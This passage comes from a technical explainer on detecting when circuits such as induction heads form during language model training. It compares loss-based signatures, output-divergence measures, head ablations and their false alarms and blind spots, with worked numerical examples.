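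Losses take up much less storage than weights, so a developer can record them more often, by running the current model on a fixed set of texts every few updates and saving only the results. Ten thousand losses take up about 40 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model take up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Recording losses often and saving weights less often would show when the model's behaviour starts to change, but it would remain uncertain when the circuit starts to form.

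The formula is only a guide to where to look. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update with contexts of 8,192 tokens, or about 128 texts per batch. For these settings, the formula predicts an onset near 0.4 billion tokens, but they saw the score rise from about 2.5 billion, so a schedule built tightly around the prediction would have ended before the event. Their contexts were longer than any in the fit, and they raised the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, compared with the first 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' runs. The predicted and observed onsets also come from different measures.

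Very large batches are another reason for caution. Aoyama and colleagues found that, with 1,024-token texts, the onset changed little once batches exceeded 128 texts. This suggests that increasing the batch size eventually stops reducing the number of updates before onset.

### Looking for any change in the output distribution

All the loss signatures depend on choosing which tokens or positions to watch. A more general detector compares the model's whole output distribution at neighbouring checkpoints and looks for times when it changes unusually fast. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token, one suitable measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each with their average $m$:

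$$J(p,q) = \tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $J$ is zero if the distributions are identical and $\ln 2$ if they have no tokens in common. The detector averages $J$ over many positions in a fixed set of texts and plots the average against training time.

$J$ can reveal changes that the loss misses. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and one wrong token the other 0.5. If it later moves the wrong token's 0.5 to a different wrong token, the loss stays at 0.69 nats, but $J$ is 0.35. Improvements and deteriorations both add to the total instead of cancelling.

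$J$ needs a correction when checkpoints are unevenly spaced. When the predictions change at a slow, steady rate, $J$ grows with the square of the gap between checkpoints. If each checkpoint is saved at twice the training step of the previous one, uncorrected values of $J$ would therefore show a large artificial increase late in training. Dividing the square root of $J$ by the gap largely removes this problem, provided the gaps are short compared with the time the change takes.

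Because the detector is general, it also picks up changes other than the one of interest. Predictions change fastest at the very start of training, and a peak can also come from a change in the learning rate or the data, or from a move to a partial solution, such as learning to choose between the labels in the context. Averaging over ordinary text also dilutes a change that affects few tokens. Running the detector separately on natural text, repeated random tokens and heuristic-breaking examples would help with this, but would again require choosing inputs.

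A test based on losses alone cannot detect a new mechanism before the model's outputs first change. If two checkpoints give the same probabilities on every test input, no calculation on those probabilities can tell them apart, however much the weights have changed. When the heads that Hoogland and colleagues followed began to compose, the evidence was in the weights.

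## How reliable the signatures are: confirmations, false alarms and missed changes

The most direct way to check a loss signature is to change whether the circuit can form and see whether the signature follows. Olsson and colleagues did this with a modified transformer that has what they call smeared keys. An ordinary one-layer model can't build the induction circuit because the key at each position carries no record of the token before it. In the modified model, each attention head mixes in the previous key itself:

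$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, $\alpha$ is a number each head learns during training, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a fraction between 0 and 1. The first position keeps its ordinary key.

Suppose a head has learned a fraction of 0.1, and a query for A scores 10 against the key of an A and zero against any other. In the sequence X A B C A, nine tenths of the key at B's position comes from the preceding A, so that position scores 9. Only one tenth of the key at each A's position comes from that A, so those positions score 1, while X and C score zero. After the softmax, B gets 99.9% of the attention, so a single head finds the token that followed the earlier A, which otherwise takes two heads.

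Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, otherwise in exactly the same way as their other small models. If induction causes the jump in the in-context learning score, the one-layer model should show the jump, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction were only one of several major causes, part of the rise in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer model's score now rose, and the two-layer model's score rose earlier than it had without smeared keys. Şahin and colleagues intervened in the opposite direction with HAPAX training, and the jump disappeared.

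The one-layer result also helps answer the objection that models may learn at this point how to combine layers in general. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so learning to combine layers can't explain its jump. But the modification lets a head search for any pair of adjacent tokens, so the model could also use it to learn better rules about common phrases. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, and that bigger models might use others too.

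In the same experiment, the one-layer model's score jumps even though the model has no previous-token head. The score responds to looking up what followed an earlier match, but it cannot identify which components do this.

### Removing heads from trained models

The head-removal experiments test the connection in finished circuits. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model once and recorded where every head attended, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the later heads' attention held at the recorded values. This separates a head's contribution to the prediction from its influence on where later heads attend. However, removing a previous-token head then leaves the induction head's attention intact, so the method can miss half of the circuit.

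In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This is the best evidence that the score tracks the circuit over time, because it comes from many checkpoints. For small models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues are confident that induction heads raise the score, but they say they have only suggestive evidence that these heads are its main source.

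The 2022 study did not remove heads from its large models. The largest has 1,600 heads, so removing each one and testing on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens would mean processing about 8.2 billion tokens per checkpoint. For those models, the study's evidence is mainly that the heads and the score change in the same training window. Kapl and colleagues have since disabled groups of heads in 3-billion-parameter models, and their results support the link between induction heads and the score. They did this only at the end of training, so their experiment can't show whether the score and the circuit appeared together.

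A head-removal test can also fail to confirm a correct signature. In the image-labelling task of Singh and colleagues, removing the strongest of eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy only to around 98%. Keeping that head and removing the other seven also left accuracy at around 98%, so the weaker heads could together replace the strongest one. Someone who removed heads one at a time would find almost no effect and might wrongly dismiss the drop in loss as a false alarm. Removing all the heads but one gives a clearer answer.

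### Events that resemble a new mechanism

Several ordinary events in training can move the readings when no new mechanism has formed.

| Event | Readings it can move | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Change in learning rate, weight decay or batch size | Average loss, and sometimes the others | A one-layer model on the same schedule |
| Change in the data mixture | Training loss, and the ICL score if computed on training text | A fixed evaluation set |
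| Longer training texts | Training loss | Evaluation texts of fixed length |
| Worse prediction of early tokens | ICL score | A plot of both losses |
| Copying by another route | Second-copy loss, ICL score and loss on repeated tokens | Varied gaps and shuffled segments |
| Less confidence in a heuristic | Loss on heuristic-breaking examples | Loss on heuristic-following examples |

A new data mixture can change the training loss before the model has learned anything from it. The text that Olsson and colleagues used for their small models included about 10% Python code. Suppose a model's loss is 1.5 nats on code and 3.0 nats on everything else. If the share of code rises from 10% to 30%, the training loss drops from 2.85 to 2.55 nats with no change in the weights. A fixed evaluation set removes this immediate effect, but its loss can still change as the model learns from the new mixture,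 and text with more repetition may even encourage induction heads to form.

Longer texts have a similar effect because they contain more late tokens, which are easier to predict. If the loss falls by 0.12 nats with every doubling of position, doubling the length of the training texts lowers the average loss by about 0.12 nats. A mechanism that improved 31.7% of tokens by 0.4 nats would lower the average loss by almost the same amount.

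A change to the training schedule is harder to rule out as the cause when it coincides with the suspected event. The two largest models of Olsson and colleagues were trained on more tokens per step after about 2.15 billion tokens, shortly before the window in which their scores jumped. The increase probably wasn't the cause, because the four smaller models went through the phase change without it. In a single run, the most direct control is to go back to a checkpoint from before the schedule change and continue training with the old settings. If the reading still moves at about the same time, the new settings did not cause it.

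Internal measures also give false alarms. In the depth-grown model that Kapl and colleagues trained, early duplications of layers lowered the prefix-matching scores, which quickly recovered. Someone unaware of the duplication could mistake the recovery for a second circuit forming. Counting high-scoring heads would also mislead, because ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the finished model descended from two heads that already scored highly before the first duplication.

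### Three circuits and a smooth accuracy curve

The opposite error is missing a change that occurred. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a setting in which a model builds three circuits in turn. Each sequence shows four items with their labels, then a fifth that the model has to label. There are 64 classes of item, 32 labels and three tasks, each assigning labels to the classes differently. All the pairs in a sequence follow the same task, and the fifth item is not among the first four, so the model has to work out the task from the examples instead of copying a label.

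The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small network that chooses the label. Its accuracy rose in three steps, each with a drop in loss:

| Circuit | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | The fifth item attends to itself | The fifth item attends to itself | 30–40% |
| Semi-context | The fifth item attends to the labels | The fifth item attends to itself | about 75% |
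| Full-context | Each label attends to its item | The fifth item attends to the labels | 100% |

Minegishi and colleagues measured these patterns with three averages of attention weights. If $A_{j,k}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $k$, and the fifth item is at position 9, they are

$$\text{self} = A_{9,9}, \qquad \text{labels} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} A_{9,2k}, \qquad \text{pairs} = \frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4} A_{2k,2k-1}$$

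All three measures shifted at the jumps in accuracy. When there was only one task and the context always included the answer, the model formed an ordinary induction head in a single jump.

The non-context circuit relies on what the weights store about the fifth item. It narrows the answer to the item's labels under the three tasks but cannot choose between them, so it is right about a third of the time. The semi-context circuit also uses the labels in the sequence, but not how they are paired with the items.

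To explain how that helps, Minegishi and colleagues analysed a simpler version with two tasks, $K$ classes and $K$ labels, in which no class appears twice in a sequence. The model knows the two possible labels for the fifth item. The correct one can't appear earlier, because in the current task it belongs only to the fifth item's class. If the other label appears, the model can therefore rule it out. The four example items come from the remaining $K-1$ classes, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise the model has to guess, which gives an accuracy of

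$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This is 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predictions almost exactly.

The formula also shows how a circuit can become hard to detect in the loss when there are many classes. If the model is certain whenever it can rule out a label, the new circuit lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.30 nats with 8 classes, but only to 0.60 nats with 32. In the full task with 128 or 256 classes, accuracy jumped straight from the first plateau to the last. A copying test would not help here, because this circuit treats a label's presence in the context as evidence against that label.

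Two further experiments connect the plateaus to the circuits. When Minegishi and colleagues removed everything except one phase's attention patterns before training, accuracy levelled off at that phase's value. In the second experiment, which needs only the model's outputs, they shuffled the labels among the four example items. Shuffling should not affect the semi-context circuit, which doesn't use the pairing of items and labels, and accuracy on shuffled examples did rise when that circuit formed. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that language models lose little few-shot accuracy when the labels in their examples are random, and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits may explain this.

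All of these results come from models with one head per layer. With 2, 4, 8 or 16 heads, accuracy rose smoothly, without distinct phases. In the two-head model, one head settled on the non-context pattern while the other developed the full-context pattern. Around step 30,000, the second head had a semi-context pattern and its attention measures changed markedly, but the accuracy curve showed no jump or other sign of the change.

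Minegishi and colleagues infer that circuits in large language models may also change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Their experiment makes this plausible, but its multi-head curves plot accuracy, and loss curves might have revealed more. Shuffling the labels at every checkpoint might also have shown the intermediate circuit. Their only evidence from a real language model comes from the fully trained GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On a sentiment task, its earlier layers linked labels to their examples more strongly, and its later layers attended more to the labels. This pattern resembles the full-context circuit, but a fully trained model can't show how the circuit formed.

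Averaging over tasks can also hide changes. When the researchers made one task much more common than the others, the average accuracy curve hardly changed, but the curves for individual tasks did. The model memorised the common task first and skipped the non-context stage on the rarer ones.

### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose a mechanism with no sign in the training loss. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that in-context learning can appear during training and later fade. Kapl and colleagues saw the same pattern on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters followed by a ninth image to label. Each character class always had the same label, and the ninth image's class always appeared among the first eight, so the model could either look up the label in the context or remember it from training.

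To tell these apart, they gave the models two kinds of test sequence. One used new classes with labels reassigned for every sequence, so that only the context could help. The other used familiar classes but left the ninth image's class out of the context, so the models had to rely on memory. Accuracy on the first test rose early in training, then gradually declined as accuracy on the second improved.

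A hypothetical example shows why the training data could hide such a replacement. Suppose either method is enough to get the right answer and the two fail independently.

| | Context works | Memory works | Right on training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 98% | 10% | 98.2% |
| Later | 30% | 97% | 97.9% |

The model has mostly stopped using the context, but its training accuracy is almost the same. When Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels in every training sequence, so that memorizing them could not help, every type of model they tried came close to 100% by a million steps. The decline therefore seems to depend on memorization being available as a competing solution. It also varied with architecture, as the looped and depth-grown models kept more of their in-context ability than an ordinary 12-layer model.

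The replacement may still use the context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) describes the later strategy as a hybrid that relies on stored associations but also uses the labels in the context, and that shares parts with the strategy it replaces. Deleting the context could still raise such a model's loss, so comparing losses with and without it might miss the change. Reassigning the labels would reveal the change, because the stored associations would then give wrong answers.

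It is less clear whether something similar happens to induction in large language models. Olsson and colleagues found that the ICL score stays nearly constant after the phase change, but this does not rule it out, so it makes sense to keep running the tests long after the first jump.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Some jumps come from the way researchers score the outputs. A metric that gives no credit for partial progress can make a steady improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

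Suppose the correct token has only one plausible alternative, and let $z$ be the model's logit for the correct token minus its logit for the alternative. If $z$ rises steadily from −6 to 6 during training, the probability of the correct token at each point is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Difference in scores | Probability | Loss (nats) | Top choice | Six such tokens all right when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
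| −6 | 0.2% | 6.00 | wrong | almost never |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | wrong | almost never |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | tied | 1.6% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | right | 47% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | right | 99% |

Almost nine tenths of the fall in loss happens before the right token becomes the top choice. The argument therefore applies to top-choice accuracy on both repeated random tokens and heuristic-breaking examples. It applies most strongly to tests that require several correct tokens in a row. It has less force against the average loss, the second-copy loss and the ICL score, which are averages of log-probabilities or differences between such averages.

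The choice of metric can't explain every sudden drop in loss either. In their clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept the same metric and turned a sudden drop into a smooth fall by supplying parts of the circuit.

Measures based on attention weights are more likely than the loss to make a steady change look abrupt, because a head turns its scores into weights through a softmax, which is nonlinear. Suppose the right position competes with 49 others, and its lead over their scores grows steadily from 0 to 8. Its attention weight rises from 2% to 98%, but most of the rise, from 13% to 89%, happens as the lead grows from 2 to 6. A prefix-matching score can therefore look abrupt when the underlying scores change steadily. Minegishi and colleagues found abrupt changes in attention even where the accuracy curve was smooth. The circuit did change, but perhaps less suddenly than its attention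 weights did.

### Combining the four signatures

The signatures have different weaknesses, so it helps to compute several of them at the same checkpoints.

| Signature | Responds to | Main false alarm | Main blind spot | Cheapest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss and loss on individual tokens | Any large enough change in predictions | New schedule or data | Changes on few tokens | Compare repeated with non-repeated tokens in a fixed set of texts |
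| ICL score | Late predictions improving more than early ones | Early predictions getting worse | Mechanisms that help equally at both positions | Plot both losses |
| Second-copy loss | Copying, by any route | Simple copying that ignores order | Mechanisms that don't copy | Shuffle the second copy |
| Loss on heuristic-breaking examples | The model overriding a particular heuristic | Less confidence in that heuristic | A different rule with the same answers | Track heuristic-following examples too |

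Suppose a model's average loss has fallen slightly between two checkpoints, and its developer wants to know whether the model has learned to copy or to infer a task from examples. In the heuristic-breaking test, each prompt gives several English words with their translations into French, Spanish or German, then a new English word. The correct translation never appears in the prompt, so copying always gives a wrong answer. At the first checkpoint, the model knows all three translations of the new word but ignores the examples, and gives each translation a probability of one third.

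| Reading (nats, invented) | First checkpoint | Later, if it copies | Later, if it infers the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| ICL score | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Second-copy loss | 11.5 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Second half after unrelated random tokens | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Translation prompts | 1.10 | 1.79 | 0.05 |

The average loss falls in both cases, and the ICL score barely changes in the second. The second-copy loss and the translation loss distinguish the two. A model that has learned to copy predicts the second copy much better, but if it moves half of its probability onto words from the prompt, the probability of the right translation drops from one third to one sixth. A model that has learned to infer the language gives the right translation a probability of 0.95 and is no better at repeating random tokens. If both losses fell, both mechanisms might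 have formed between the two checkpoints, and the developer would need intermediate checkpoints to tell which formed first.

The developer could then shuffle the translations among the example words, as Minegishi and colleagues did with labels. If the loss stays at 0.05 nats, the model probably recognises the language of the answers without using the pairs. If the loss rises, the model uses the pairs too.

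Agreement between readings is weaker evidence when the same event can move them all. If each of three readings triples the odds that a mechanism has formed, and their errors are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27. If a change in the training data moves all three whenever it moves one, seeing all three move only triples the odds. The translation test adds more evidence than a second version of the ICL score would, because fewer events can affect both the test and the second-copy loss.

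The false-alarm and miss rates of these signatures are unknown, because no published study appears to have measured them across many training runs. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, but with one run each, and only a few were ordinary one-layer models, in which the circuit could not form. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require many runs without the mechanism, and estimating the miss rate would require many runs in which internal measurements confirm that it formed. If a signature gave no false alarms in 20 independent runs without the mechanism, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 such runs with no false alarms.
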